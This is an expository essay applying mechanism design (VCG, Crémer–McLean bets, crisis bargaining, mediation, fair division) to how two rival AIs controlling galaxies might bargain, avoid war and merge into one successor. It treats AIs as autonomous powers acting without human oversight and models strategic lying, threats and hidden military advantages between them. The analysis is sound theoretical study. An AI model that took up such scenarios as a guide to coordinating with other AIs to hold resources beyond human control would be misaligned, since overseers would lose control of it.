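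Suppose an agent ignores its true type and reports one drawn at random from the types it might have had. The others report honestly and their types are independent of its own, so the mechanism selects each outcome with its usual frequency. The agent's expected payment is then its average payment across all its types, which fixed payments can set to zero. Reporting at random therefore gives the agent exactly what the lottery would. Honest reporting is at least as good, so the agent is willing to join whatever its type.

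In the galaxy example, the efficient decision gives each agent the galaxy half the time, so the fallback is a coin toss. If B's value lies between 0 and 1/2, A wins three quarters of the time, so a 75–25 lottery works. For a full merger, the lottery would be over the possible successor goals, including compromises. If the agents' utilities are convex in the allocation, an actual lottery may not be necessary, because the fallback can be the average allocation, such as half of the galaxy each.

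Segal and Whinston's paper on property rights also considers a fallback called a liability rule, under which A may take the galaxy but must pay B a fixed price. An efficient balanced merger is still impossible, because a B whose value equals the price is as hard to include as an agent with no claim, but the shortfall is smaller. With a price of 1/2, A takes the galaxy whenever its value for it exceeds 1/2, and the pair gets 5/8 without any negotiation. An efficient merger then needs a subsidy of 2/3 − 5/8 = 1/24, a quarter of what it needs when A can take the galaxy for nothing.

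Both ideas come from settings where courts enforce property rights, and two rival AIs may have no court. The stronger one can't credibly promise to accept a coin toss if it could win a war afterwards. Arms limits could bring the odds of winning a war closer to even, but if A already knows its value, the limits would have to be negotiated under the old odds. By the revelation principle, the two agreements together can't achieve more than a single merger negotiated at 90–10. The fallback therefore has to be in place before the agents learn their types, which puts most of the responsibility on whoever builds the AIs.

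### Bets between agents with correlated types

The 21% threshold also depends on the agents' types being independent. When types are correlated, bets on the other agents' reports can help with participation as well as budget balance, because the rule no longer has to leave agents a surplus to keep them honest. Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean developed this idea in 1985 and 1988.

Suppose each agent values the galaxy at either 0.4 or 0.8, and the other agent's value is the same as its own with probability $p$, which is above 1/2. Someone outside the merger offers A a bet with a stake $y$. A receives $(1-p)y$ if the two reports match and pays $py$ if they differ. If A is honest, the bet is worth

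$$p(1-p)y - (1-p)py = 0.$$

If A lies, the reports match with probability $1-p$, and A loses $(2p-1)y$ on the bet on average. With a large enough stake, this loss outweighs any gain from lying. An honest agent breaks even on average, so it has no reason to refuse the bet. The other payments can then leave each type with whatever it needs to join, even if the odds are 100–0.

With more types, the method requires that no type's beliefs be a mixture of the beliefs of other types. Suppose an agent could be type L, M or H, and M's beliefs are halfway between those of L and H. A bet for M would have to break even for an honest M and lose money for an L or H that pretends to be M. But M's expected return on any bet is the average of L's and H's, so if they both lose money, M does too.

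Two merging AIs also have nobody outside the merger to offer the bets. B could profit by misreporting its own value if it took the other side of A's bet. If each agent offered the other the same bet, the two bets would cancel out.

Kosenok and Severinov, in the 2004 version of *Individually Rational, Balanced-Budget Bayesian Mechanisms and the Informed Principal Problem*, show when bets can work without an outsider. They add a requirement called identifiability to Crémer and McLean's condition. Whenever lying makes the pattern of reports differ from the one honesty would produce, at least one agent must be able to make a report that rules that agent out as the only liar. The payments can then punish a liar without rewarding another agent for making an honest agent look guilty.

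Together, the two conditions are necessary and sufficient for every decision rule with a non-negative expected total gain to have a balanced, truthful and voluntary payment rule, whatever the agents' values. When they hold, the agents can also divide the expected gain in any way they like. With three or more agents, both conditions hold for nearly all beliefs if no agent has more types than there are combinations of the others' types. This isn't guaranteed with two agents, so a third party with even a little relevant information of its own could make an efficient merger possible between two AIs that couldn't manage one alone.

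Kosenok and Severinov show that, under the same general conditions, an agent that already knows its type can propose an efficient mechanism that gives it the entire expected gain. The agents that didn't propose it get only their fallback.

Critics object that weakly correlated types require very large stakes. To deter a lie that would gain an agent 0.1, the stake in the example must be 0.17 if $p$ is 0.8, 1 if $p$ is 0.55, and 5 if $p$ is 0.51. In the last case, an honest agent pays 2.55 almost half the time, although the disputed galaxy is worth at most 0.8. Hellwig describes such mechanisms as highly non-robust. He also points out that Kosenok and Severinov's condition fails if the agents' values come independently from one distribution that depends on an unknown common factor. Two AIs built by similar methods might fit that description. A voluntary, balanced merger may still be possible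 for particular values, which Hellwig treats as an open question.

Zvika Neeman and Aviad Heifetz also object that the method needs each agent's beliefs to reveal its values. If two types of A value the galaxy differently but have exactly the same beliefs about B, no bet on B's report can separate them. Heifetz and Neeman argued in 2006 that beliefs seldom reveal values. Gizatulina (2009), in *Essays in Mechanism Design*, reports joint work with Hellwig that reaches the opposite conclusion if all agents start from the same prior and differ only in the information they have received. Which conclusion fits AIs better depends on whether their goals come from a shared training method or from accidents of each one's own training.

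### Agents that can quit late

So far, an agent that joins has to accept the result. But an AI that has agreed to a merger may still control its resources when it learns what it owes, and it could then back out. Under Crémer and McLean's bets, an honest agent that loses would often rather take its fallback than pay.

Compte and Jehiel point out in *On Quitting Rights in Mechanism Design* that nobody can force a party to sign a contract, and that many contracts also let a party leave after signing. Most employees can resign, for example, while employers are usually more constrained. A merger could be just as lopsided if one AI hands over its resources first, because the other could still quit.

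Compte and Jehiel, in *Veto Constraint in Mechanism Design*, study two parties that divide a known total, each of which privately knows what it would get elsewhere. Each party has a veto, which guarantees it at least its outside option in every case, and no outsider adds money. They show that some inefficiency is then inevitable, however the outside options are correlated, as long as each party has some private information. The veto is a stronger requirement than ensuring that honest agents never regret joining, because a party that misreports can also quit if the lie turns out badly, which limits how much it can lose on a bet.

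*Conflict with Quitting Rights* applies a similar idea to a dispute over an indivisible object, where only one side has private information and the payoff from litigation depends on what the other side believes. If either side can quit at any stage, no budget-balanced settlement can guarantee both sides their payoffs from conflict.

The order of events in a merger therefore affects which constraint applies. If the AIs report their values first and hand over their resources later, each can compare its actual result with a war and leave if war would be better. If they hand over their resources before anyone opens the reports, neither can leave afterward, so the interim constraint applies. Both would then have to commit everything to a successor whose goal is still unsettled, and it would be dangerous for either to do so alone.

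## When strength, and not only values, is private

The 21% threshold assumes that both agents know the odds of a conflict. In practice, an AI probably knows more about its own weapons and plans than its rival does. If A has a secret advantage, B's fallback is worse than B thinks. Economists call values interdependent when one agent's private information changes what an outcome, or the fallback, is worth to another agent. Interdependent values undermine the VCG mechanism, and private information about strength can also make some risk of war unavoidable.

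### Why the VCG proof fails

VCG payments make honesty best because an agent's report can affect its payment only by changing the decision. Suppose now that A's value depends on B's information as well as its own. The mechanism has to work out A's value from both reports, so B's Groves payment contains the term

$$v_A\big(d^*(r_A, r_B),\, r_A,\, r_B\big).$$

B's payment depends on its report $r_B$ in two ways. The report helps to pick the decision, as before, but it also changes the amount B receives for any given decision. B therefore no longer wants what the mechanism maximises. B gained this way earlier, when it lowered its own price by falsely reporting that the surveyed galaxy was poor in metals.

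Private strength affects the fallbacks in a similar way. If A claims to be stronger, it seems to need a larger share, and B seems able to insist on less. Any rule that sets shares by the reported fallbacks therefore gives A more for making the claim.

### One agent that knows the odds

Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 1 to each of them, which they can divide in any proportion. A would win a conflict with probability 0.5 if A is weak and 0.8 if A is strong, and only A knows which. Conflict reduces each side's payoff by 0.1.

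| | A's payoff from conflict | B's payoff from conflict |
|---|---|---|
| A is weak | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| A is strong | 0.7 | 0.1 |

Conflict wastes 0.2 whether A is strong or weak, so there is always a division that both agents would prefer to conflict. If A's strength were known, they could divide the prize in proportion to their chances of winning. But if A can get 80% instead of 50% just by saying it is strong, a weak A will say so too.

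If no claim ever leads to conflict, A will make whichever claim brings the largest average share. Any rule that always keeps the peace must therefore give both types of A the same average share. A strong A needs at least 0.7, which leaves B at most 0.3. If B thinks that A is strong with probability $q$, B expects $0.1q + 0.4(1-q) = 0.4 - 0.3q$ from conflict. B will accept 0.3 only if $q$ is at least one third, so peace is easier to guarantee when B thinks A is more likely to be strong.

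Side payments don't help here, because paying A 0.1 is the same as giving it another tenth of the prize. In the contested galaxy example, a price could deter a false high report because the galaxy was worth less to an agent with a low value. But a weak A and a strong A value every peaceful outcome equally, so any price that deters a weak A from claiming to be strong also deters a strong A. They differ only in how they would do in a conflict, so only a risk of conflict can separate them.

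The risk of conflict can be small. Suppose $q$ is 0.2, and a claim of strength leads to conflict with probability $\pi$ and otherwise gives A 0.7. A weak A that lies expects $0.7 - 0.3\pi$, so the rule must give an honest weak A that much. B then expects $0.3 + 0.2\pi$, which equals its fallback of 0.34 when $\pi$ is 0.2. At that value, conflict breaks out in a fifth of the cases in which A is strong, or 4% of all cases. No rule that both sides would join can make conflict less likely.

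### When peace can be guaranteed

Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, prove a general version for two states that dispute a divisible prize. They assume that both know the costs of war, that the two sides' strengths are independent, and that a peaceful settlement wastes nothing. They also assume that either side can reject the final offer and fight, after drawing whatever conclusions it can from the offer. Let $P_A$ be the probability of victory that the strongest possible A expects for itself, and $P_B$ the probability of A's victory that the strongest possible B expects. Some negotiation that always avoids war exists exactly when

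$$c_A + c_B \ge P_A - P_B,$$

where $c_A$ and $c_B$ are the costs of war. In the example, $P_A$ is 0.8 and $P_B$ is $0.5 + 0.3q$, which again gives a threshold of one third.

The condition is much harder to meet when both sides have private information. Suppose the two sides' strengths, $t_A$ and $t_B$, are each spread evenly between 0 and 1, and A wins with probability $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12(t_A - t_B)$. The strongest type of either side expects to win three times in four, so the costs of war must add up to at least half the prize.

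When the condition holds, a fixed division that ignores all reports is enough to prevent war, but the agents still have to find that division. Suppose B makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer in the example. It can offer 0.7 and be sure of 0.3, or offer 0.4 and fight if A refuses, which gives it $0.6 - 0.5q$ on average. B prefers the risky offer when $q$ is below 0.6, so for any $q$ between one third and 0.6, it risks a war that a different procedure would have avoided. Fey and Ramsay find the same problem in a published model of ultimatum bargaining, where the ultimatum prevents war only if war costs twice as much as their condition requires.

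Private information about strength is a bigger obstacle to peace than private information about costs. If both sides know the odds of winning and only the costs of war are private, both always do better by dividing the stakes in proportion to those odds than by fighting. Fey and Ramsay also prove that, when strength is private, a stronger type can expect more than a weaker type only if there is some chance of war. An AI with a hidden advantage therefore can't profit from it in a settlement that is certain to be peaceful.

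A third party could make up the shortfall. In the example it would have to add $0.3(1-q) - 0.2$, or 0.04 when $q$ is 0.2. A merger may not need that help, because the successor creates value of its own. If both agents know that merging adds 0.1 to the total, a peaceful deal exists whatever B believes about A's strength.

### Mediators that keep secrets

The rule with a 4% risk of war gives a weak A 0.64 and B 0.36. If B can see this division before it is bound, it can tell that A is weak and will prefer to fight, which is worth 0.4 to it. A weak A that has revealed itself can therefore get at most 0.6, so the risk of war after a claim of strength has to rise to one third to keep a weak A from claiming to be strong. War then breaks out in 6.7% of all cases.

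Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015), in *Mediation and Peace*, show how a mediator who cannot enforce anything can avoid this extra risk. In the example, the mediator hears A's claim in private and then proposes a division that either side may refuse.

- If A says that it is weak, the mediator proposes 60% for A three times in five and 70% otherwise.
- If A says that it is strong, the mediator walks away one time in five and otherwise proposes 70% for A.

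When B sees a proposal of 70% for A, it can't tell which claim A made. It puts the probability that A is strong at exactly one third, so it is only just willing to accept. A weak A gets 0.64 on average, and the risk of war is back to 4%.

In their own model, both sides may be strong or weak, and war shrinks the prize. They prove that a mediator achieves the same chance of peace as an arbitrator who can impose a settlement. For example, suppose each side is strong with probability 1/2, war destroys a fifth of the prize, and a strong side expects to win 80% of the remaining prize against a weak one. By their formulas, war then breaks out 14% of the time under the best arbitration or mediation. If the two sides instead announce their strength to each other openly and honestly, the lowest chance of war they can achieve is 21%.

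The mediator must be impartial, keep the reports confidential and be able to commit to walking away. The last requirement is hard to meet. In the numerical example, the mediator walks away four times in seven when both sides claim to be strong, and never otherwise. Two strong sides would each get 0.4 from fighting and 0.5 from an even split, so both would gain by resuming talks. If the sides expect talks to resume, weak ones will claim to be strong. Hörner and colleagues find that a mediator who can't commit to walking away is no more effective than direct talks.

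### Information about more than one thing

Interdependent values can also distort the decision about what the successor should do. A modified VCG mechanism can fix this if each agent's information is a single number. Suppose A's number is 0.6 and B's is 0.4, and the galaxy is worth an agent's own number plus half of the other's. A values it at 0.8 and B at 0.7, so A should win. The mechanism charges A 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, which is what the galaxy would be worth to A if its number only tied B's. A's report doesn't affect this price, and A gains from winning exactly when its number is higher than B's.

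The repair works only if each agent's number affects its own value more than the other's. Otherwise the efficient decision would favour the agent with the lower number, and the other agent would have a reason to understate its own. Even when this condition holds, honest reporting is no longer a dominant strategy. If B falsely reports 0.55, an honest A wins and pays 0.825 for something worth 0.8. *Efficient and Dominance Solvable Auctions with Interdependent Valuations* points out that extensions of VCG to interdependent values have many equilibria, a large number of them inefficient.

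An AI usually knows more than one relevant thing, such as how much its goals would benefit from a galaxy and how rich the galaxy is. In *Efficient Design with Interdependent Valuations*, Jehiel and Moldovanu (2001) prove that in such cases a rule that is both efficient and truthful almost never exists, even if honesty only has to be best on average.

Suppose each agent has a private number, which matters only to that agent, and a shared number, which matters to both agents. An agent's value for the galaxy is its private number plus half the sum of the two shared numbers.

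| | Private number | Shared number | Contribution to A's value | Contribution to B's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type X | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Type Y | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

The efficient decision gives the galaxy to X when B's private number is below 0.6, but to Y only when it is below 0.2. Yet X and Y value the galaxy equally, so they rank every combination of winning chances and payments the same way, and the best report for X is also the best for Y. The rule can therefore treat them differently only if both are indifferent between the two reports, which is possible only for exceptional values.

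An earlier version of the paper, Jehiel and Moldovanu (1999), points out that this failure persists no matter how little one agent's information affects the other's value. But the loss shrinks as this effect weakens. If each agent's value includes a fraction $b$ of the other's shared number, a truthful rule that ignores this effect when it picks the winner loses at most $b$.

Their main theorem covers choices among several outcomes, which is closer to a full merger. Suppose A has one piece of information about each possible successor goal, and each piece affects both agents' values for that goal. An efficient truthful rule can exist only if A's share of the total effect is the same for every goal, because payments cannot otherwise correct for the gap between A's stake and the total stake. No such rule exists, for example, if A's information about a compromise matters equally to both agents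 but its information about its own goal matters mostly to A. A's share is the same for every goal when values are private or the agents are suitably symmetric, but otherwise only by coincidence.

Jehiel and Moldovanu allow payments of any size from any source, so this impossibility doesn't come from budget balance. It does rely on the agents' information being independent. Jehiel and Moldovanu suspect that correlated information would make some positive results possible.

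### Payments that wait for the results

The impossibility also assumes that the payments are final before anyone sees how the decision turned out. Mezzetti (2004), in *Mechanism Design with Interdependent Valuations*, drops this assumption. His mechanism makes the decision based on the agents' reports of their information, then sets the final payments after the agents observe what the decision was worth to them. An efficient mechanism exists in this setting.

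The simplest version pays each agent whatever the others report having gained, minus an amount that the agent can't affect. If B honestly reports that the surveyed galaxy is rich, A takes it and later reports a gain of 0.8, so B receives 0.8. If B claims the galaxy is poor, B takes it and gets 0.5, and A reports a gain of zero. B therefore does better by 0.3 when it reports honestly. Types X and Y also no longer have the same preferences, because Y now receives 0.4 more than X when B gets the galaxy.

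The weak point is the second round of reports. A's report of its gain affects only B's payment, so A has no reason either to lie or to be honest, and a spiteful A could report nothing. If A has to fund B's payment, as it would in a balanced merger of two, A gains by understating what it got. The mechanism also doesn't ensure that agents want to join. Kunimoto and Zhang (2020), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade with Interdependent Values*, give a two-party trading example in which a two-stage rule of this kind is efficient and truthful but never guarantees voluntary participation.

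A merged successor might avoid the second round of reports. Before merging, A could report that the galaxy is worth 0.8 to it if rich and 0.2 if poor. The successor would act on B's claim about the metals, survey the galaxy later, and calculate the Clarke tax from what it found. If B had lied, B's side would owe 0.8 for a galaxy worth 0.5 to it. By then A and B would no longer exist, so the successor would have to collect the tax by moving resources from B's goal to A's. It would need to keep some resources uncommitted until the results came in, which could take a very long time for a distant galaxy. The survey would show whether the galaxy was rich, but the successor would still depend on A's original report for how much A cared about metals, which A could have exaggerated.

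Strength is a harder case, because a successful merger never shows who would have won the war. But the successor would inherit both sides' weapons and records, and might be able to estimate the odds from them. In the example, A and B could agree in advance that A's goal gets 80% of the prize if the successor finds that A was strong and 50% if it finds A was weak. Each outcome is better for both sides than fighting, whatever B believed beforehand, and A doesn't have to report its strength.

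This is a form of inspection, but its timing removes one of the main objections. A strong AI may refuse to show its rival a secret weapon because the rival could then prepare for it, but after the merger there is no rival left. A weak AI would still have a reason to plant decoys or false records before handing everything over. Some advantages, such as a plan for a surprise attack, might also leave little for the successor to examine.

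## What can serve as payment between rival agents

The agents have so far paid each other in "units of other resources", each worth the same to both of them whatever happened. Some rival AIs would have such a resource and others would not, depending on what each could do with extra matter to further its goal.

### The conditions on the resource

Transferable utility puts three conditions on the payment resource. It has to lie outside the contested decision, so that a unit is worth the same to an agent whatever the decision. Both agents have to value it, because charging an agent something it doesn't value won't deter it from lying. And each extra unit has to be worth as much as the last, over the whole range of possible payments. An agent for which the last condition holds is also risk-neutral, so it values an even chance of one unit as much as half a unit for certain.

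For a fixed decision, each way of dividing the payment resource between two agents gives a pair of payoffs, which can be plotted as a point. The outer edge of these points is the decision's frontier. Demuynck and Potoms (2018) explain in *Weakening Transferable Utility* that under transferable utility, with payoffs suitably scaled, every frontier is a straight line with slope minus one, because the payee gains exactly what the payer gives up. A better decision moves the line outwards without changing its shape.

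The agents might also pay in a basket of resources that they can trade at market prices. *When Do Market Games Have Transferable Utility?* (Bergstrom and Varian, 1985) shows that, under some regularity conditions, utility is then transferable exactly when the agents' utilities fit the Gorman polar form. In this form, an extra unit of wealth adds the same amount to every agent's utility, however rich the agent is.

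### Paying through the successor

Agents that merge hand over everything they own to their successor, so B could not keep any matter that A gave it as payment just before the merger. The payment therefore has to be a commitment about what the successor will do with its resources.

Suppose agents A and B each bring one unit of undisputed matter, and under the expected-externality mechanism A reports a value of 0.9 for the galaxy and B reports 0.6. A wins the galaxy and owes B a net 0.225 units of matter. The successor must then use the galaxy and 0.775 units of matter for A's goal, and 1.225 units for B's. The payment is now part of the merged objective, which looks more like two budgets than a weighted sum of two goals.

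Because one successor spends both budgets, it can look for uses that serve both goals at once. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on how people with different moral views might share the future, calls these "hybrid goods". Its example is a society whose members are very blissful and very wise, which could satisfy both people who value only bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom.

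Hybrid goods make a merger more valuable, but they make payments less effective. Suppose a unit of matter can produce 1 unit of value for A, or 1 for B, or a hybrid worth 0.8 to each. If the successor makes only hybrids, moving a unit from A's budget to B's changes nothing, because it becomes a hybrid either way. To pay A, the successor has to switch a unit from hybrids to the good that only A values. A gains 0.2 and B loses 0.8, so three quarters of what B gives up is lost.

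The agents may still be able to agree. If A has a 90% chance of winning a costless war, it expects 0.9 per unit of matter from fighting and 0.8 from hybrids. The successor can use half the matter for A's own good and half for hybrids, which gives A 0.9 and B 0.4, compared with the 0.1 B would expect from war. But payments that sum to zero in matter no longer sum to zero in value, so budget-balancing mechanisms don't work as described.

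### Four kinds of agent

An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible and one that wants as many thumbtacks as possible both have goals that grow in proportion to resources. They meet the conditions for side payments almost perfectly but have little use for them. If the contested galaxy is made of ordinary matter, both value it by its mass, so neither has anything private to report and it doesn't matter which of them gets the galaxy. They gain from merging only if some resources suit one goal better, if hybrid objects can serve both goals, or if a war between them would be destructive.

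Forethought reaches a similar conclusion about moral views that value resources in proportion to their quantity, wherever and whenever they are. If each view has a very specific best use for resources, a compromise is unlikely to achieve much more than each side could with its own share. Having similar goals doesn't help, since two people who worship different gods have less to trade with each other than either has with an environmentalist. The essay lists some differences that do leave room for trade, such as differences in impatience, attitudes to risk and preferences for particular places.

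**One agent's goal may be easy to satisfy.** Suppose B needs only 1% of all resources to achieve everything it wants, and has a 40% chance of winning a war against A. A merger can guarantee B that 1% and leave A with 99%, instead of the 60% A would expect from fighting. B has no reason to exaggerate its needs, since it has no use for more than 1%. Forethought describes a similar future in which people with common-sense values get the Milky Way and total utilitarians, who want as much wellbeing as possible, get all the other galaxies within reach.

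Payments fail if B ends up with more than it needs. Suppose B needs a budget of only 1% but has 3%, and the agents then disagree about something else, such as which of two probe designs the successor should use. Charging B 1% would not hurt it, so B can exaggerate how much it cares about the probes. A also cannot compensate B for giving way, because B has no use for a larger budget. Charges would work only if the agents held B's budget down to 1%, which would require them to know how much B needs.

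**Dislike of the other's goal.** If A is harmed when B's goal succeeds, paying B hurts A twice, because A loses the resources and B uses them to advance that goal. If A loses $\gamma$ for each unit that B's goal gains, and B loses $\delta$ for each unit that A's goal gains, then when A pays B one unit, A loses $1+\gamma$ and B gains $1+\delta$.

This changes less than one might expect, because losing the galaxy to B also hurts A twice. As long as $\gamma\delta$ is below 1, the agents can divide any increase in the total so that both are better off. The efficient decision is therefore still to give the galaxy to the agent whose goal gains more from it. But the most that A would pay B for the galaxy is now

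$$\frac{a + \gamma b}{1+\gamma},$$

a weighted average of the two agents' values. A's willingness to pay depends on what B knows, which is the problem of interdependent values again. The expected-externality mechanism for two agents avoids part of this problem, since Daske's result on spite means that A's dislike of B's gains gives it no reason to lie.

If $\gamma\delta$ is above 1, both agents would rather leave some resources unused. With $\gamma = 2$ and $\delta = 1$, a 60–40 division of each unit of matter gives A $0.6 - 0.8 = -0.2$ and B $0.4 - 0.6 = -0.2$, so both would prefer an empty universe. A can pay B with the least loss to itself by abandoning some of its own matter. For each unit abandoned, A loses 1 and B gains 1. If A handed the unit over instead, it would lose 3 for B to gain 2.

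If A objects only to parts of B's goal, the successor can spend the payment on the other parts, whereas A couldn't control how an independent B spent it. A more serious danger is that B can threaten to do things A hates in order to be paid not to do them. A mechanism that takes the fallback as given rewards B for making A's fallback worse. Forethought notes that on many moral views bad outcomes weigh more than good ones, so executed threats could cancel most of the value of the future even if they use only a small share of resources.

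Suppose A values the galaxy at 0.9 but has only 0.3 units of undisputed matter. If B truthfully reports 0.6, A would have to pay a Clarke tax of 0.6 to win, which it can't. If the rule caps A's bid at what it can pay, B wins, and the pair's total value is 0.3 lower than if A had won. This may be the usual situation in a merger, because the agents are deciding about nearly everything they own and have little left to pay with.

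How much an agent needs to be able to pay depends on the mechanism. In the galaxy example, the Clarke tax can be as high as 1, but no agent owes more than 1/2 on balance under the expected-externality mechanism. A has enough to pay the 0.225 it owes when B reports 0.6, but not the 0.385 it would owe if B reported 0.2. If the galaxy is divisible, A can also pay with a piece of it, but a piece worth 0.09 to A is worth only 0.06 to B, so a third of the payment is lost.

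*Efficient Ex Post Implementable Auctions and English Auctions for Bidders* (Baisa and Burkett, 2018) studies the sale of a single object to bidders who may have limited funds or be averse to risk. It assumes only that a richer bidder would pay more for the object. It gives necessary and sufficient conditions for an efficient rule under which each bidder does best by reporting honestly when rivals do, whatever the rivals' types. So limited funds don't always rule out honest reporting, but the standard payments aren't enough to secure it.

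### Strength should set shares, not weights

If utility is transferable, an AI's strength should determine lump sums, not its weight in the merged objective. An AI with a 60% chance of winning a war shouldn't get 60% of the weight. Lump sums are fixed amounts of resources that don't depend on the reports. Every decision has a straight frontier with the same slope, so the frontiers are parallel, and the decision with the largest unweighted sum of values has the outermost one. However the agents want to divide the gains, both can do at least as well on that frontier as on any other. Demuynck and Potoms make the general point that the distribution of utility doesn't affect the group's decision.

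Take the merger with three possible successors, in which A's goal is worth 10 to A and 0 to B, the compromise is worth 7 to A and 6 to B, and B's goal is worth 0 to A and 9 to B. Suppose A would win a war with probability 0.8. If the successor uses weights of 0.8 and 0.2, A's goal scores 8 and the compromise scores 6.8, so the successor picks A's goal, and A gets 10 and B gets nothing. With equal weights it picks the compromise, and B can pay A 3.5 from its other resources, leaving A with 10.5 and B with 2.5. Both do better than under the 0.8 and 0.2 weights, and better than the 8 and 1.8 they would expect from a war that consumed no resources. Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 do less damage because the successor still picks the compromise.

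This is consistent with the theorem that a Pareto optimal policy maximises some weighted sum of the agents' values. If the policy also divides a transferable resource, and values are measured in units of that resource, then moving a unit to the agent with the larger weight always increases the sum, so the policy gives that agent everything. Any other division requires equal weights.

When agents can't make transfers to each other, the weights in their shared objective have to distribute the gains from compromise. Oesterheld, in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, considers agents in distant parts of the universe, or in other universes, that can't affect one another but may still cooperate because they reason alike. No one can collect reports or enforce transfers between them. He argues that they should all maximise the same weighted sum of their utility functions,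 with weights chosen to give each of them the same gains from compromise.

The case for lump sums also fails between agents that can pay each other, in several situations:

- B may not have the 3.5 units it would need to pay A in the example. The agents may then do best with a decision that favours A directly.
- The agents may have no resource that transfers value without loss. In the example with hybrid goods, any weight for A between 0.2 and 0.8 leads to the same all-hybrid outcome, and the only way to favour A further is to make fewer hybrids.
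- Private information may rule out the efficient decision when the odds of winning are lopsided. The best voluntary rule may then favour the stronger agent, much as a larger weight would.
- The value of an extra unit may depend on how much an agent already has, or on the decision itself. Frontiers can then cross, and the best decision depends on how the agents divide the resources.

Demuynck and Potoms show that this last problem doesn't always arise when transferable utility fails. They study the Coase theorem, the claim that parties who bargain freely reach the same efficient decision however they split the gains. In their setting, the theorem holds exactly when no two frontiers cross, and curved frontiers need not cross. One of their examples involves a worker and a firm, and the worker's utility from leisure and wages needn't be linear. The frontiers don't cross because the worker's and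 firm's types affect only how much working time the job takes.

The frontiers cross if, for example, the galaxy doubles the value of whatever else its owner has, perhaps because it contains an enormous factory. An agent with $m$ units of matter then gets $m$ without the galaxy and $2m$ with it. Suppose the two agents have 100 units between them. If they want A to end up with 40, they can give A the galaxy and 20 units, which leaves B with 80, or give A 40 units and no galaxy, which leaves B with $2 \times 60 = 120$. If they want A to end up with 120, A must have the galaxy. The galaxy should therefore go to whichever agent will end up with more, so strength is relevant to the decision after all.

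### Wealth effects that make agreement easier

*Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia, 2015) uses a similar example to challenge Myerson and Satterthwaite's impossibility theorem about trade between an owner and a possible buyer. An agent with money $m$ and type $\theta$ between 0 and 1 has utility $m$ without the object and $(1+\theta)m$ with it. The theorem's assumption of transferable utility fails here, and efficient trade becomes possible.

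Their solution is a lottery in which one agent wins the object and all the money, and each agent's chance of winning equals its share of the money. Suppose A owns the galaxy and 60 of the 100 units of money, B has the other 40, and both have type 1. Without a deal, A gets 120 and B gets 40. In the lottery, A wins 200 with probability 0.6, which is still worth 120, and B wins 200 with probability 0.4, which is worth 80. For all types, the owner's expected payoff is exactly what it had without a deal, and the other agent gains. The agents don't report their types, so they can't lie about them.

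The lottery is also efficient, because money is worth more to whoever has the object, and splitting the money and the object between the agents would waste some of that value. Armstrong's random dictator is the same kind of lottery, but here it wastes nothing, because both agents need the same things together.

Garratt and Pycia's general theorem covers agents that are averse to risk and would pay more for the object if they were richer. An agent's type must also affect how much it values the object more than how much it values money. If the agents' types don't change their utilities too much, an efficient, voluntary and balanced rule exists under which honesty is best on average. This holds for every initial division of the money except possibly one.

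Wealth effects create a second source of gains. Under transferable utility, the only gain comes from giving the object to the agent that values it most. With wealth effects, suppose two agents have the same utility function and are equally well off, but one has the object and the other has more money. The owner could give up the object with a small probability and receive some money whenever it keeps the object. The owner needs less compensation for this than the other agent is willing to pay, so both gain even though neither has a higher type. These extra gains can cover the payments needed to keep the agents honest.

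When the marginal value of money falls smoothly, the rule does need reports. In one of their examples, an agent's utility is the logarithm of its money, plus its type if it has the object. If the owner reports 60 and the other agent reports 40, the owner gets 40% of the money and the other agent 60%, whoever ends up with the object. A higher report gives an agent less money but a better chance of getting the object.

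In a 2023 version of their paper, Garratt and Pycia state that efficient trade is possible if risk aversion or wealth effects are large enough, or if utility is not too sensitive to private information. The last condition may not suit two AIs that know little about each other's goals. The rule can also tolerate less private information as utilities get closer to transferable. In the 2015 version, they state that, in general, no efficient rule makes honesty best whatever the other agent's type is, so most of these rules rely on each agent's beliefs about the other. A lottery for everything leaves the loser with nothing, which gives it the strongest possible reason to back out after the draw.

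### Withholding part of each agent's share

If no outside resource can serve as payment, a rule can charge the agents in the resources they are dividing. *Mechanism Design for Fair Division* (Cole, Gkatzelis and Goel, 2012) proposes such a rule, the partial-allocation mechanism. It applies when the items are divisible and each agent's value is proportional to the size of its bundle, so that half a bundle is worth half as much.

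Their benchmark is the proportionally fair allocation, which maximises the product of the agents' values. It is the Nash bargaining solution when an agent that gets nothing has a value of zero. For agents of equal weight, the mechanism works as follows:

1. Find the proportionally fair allocation $x^*$ from the reports.
2. For each agent, find the proportionally fair allocation among the others if that agent were absent.
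3. Let each agent keep only a fraction of its share in $x^*$. The fraction is the product of the others' values in $x^*$, divided by the product of their values in the agent's absence. Discard the rest.

With two agents, B would get everything if A were absent, so A keeps the fraction $v_B(x^*)/v_B(\text{all})$ of its share and ends up with

$$\frac{v_A(x^*)\, v_B(x^*)}{v_B(\text{all})}.$$

A can't affect the denominator, and the mechanism chooses $x^*$ to maximise the numerator according to the reports, so A does best to report honestly whatever B reports. This is the VCG argument with products in place of sums. Cole and colleagues point out that the withheld part is exactly a VCG payment when the agents' values are expressed as logarithms.

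Suppose agents A and B have to divide two regions of space. A values them at 3 and 1, and B values them at 1 and 3. In the proportionally fair allocation, each agent gets its favourite region, worth 3. Without A, B would have had both regions, worth 4, so A keeps three quarters of its region, worth 2.25. B likewise keeps three quarters of its own region. If they had split both regions evenly, each would have had 2.

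Cole and colleagues prove that two agents of equal weight always get at least half of their proportionally fair value. The guarantee falls to 44% for three agents and 39% for ten, and approaches $1/e$, about 37%, as the number grows. For two agents, an even split of everything also guarantees half, gives them no reason to misreport, and discards nothing. The mechanism is better than an even split only when the agents want sufficiently different things. In symmetric examples like the two regions, each agent's favourite has to account for more than about 71% of its total value. With a single contested galaxy, the mechanism gives each agent a quarter and discards half, so two evenly matched agents would do better to fight a war that used up and destroyed nothing.

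The mechanism can also give the agents different weights, which Cole and colleagues suggest could represent bargaining power. The weights can't come from the agents' own reports. With weights of 60–40, the weaker agent is guaranteed at least 46% of the value it would get from the weighted proportionally fair allocation, and with weights of 90–10, at least 39%. If the agents instead divided every item 90–10, the weaker one might get as little as 10% of that value, so the mechanism protects a weak agent with unusual tastes much better.

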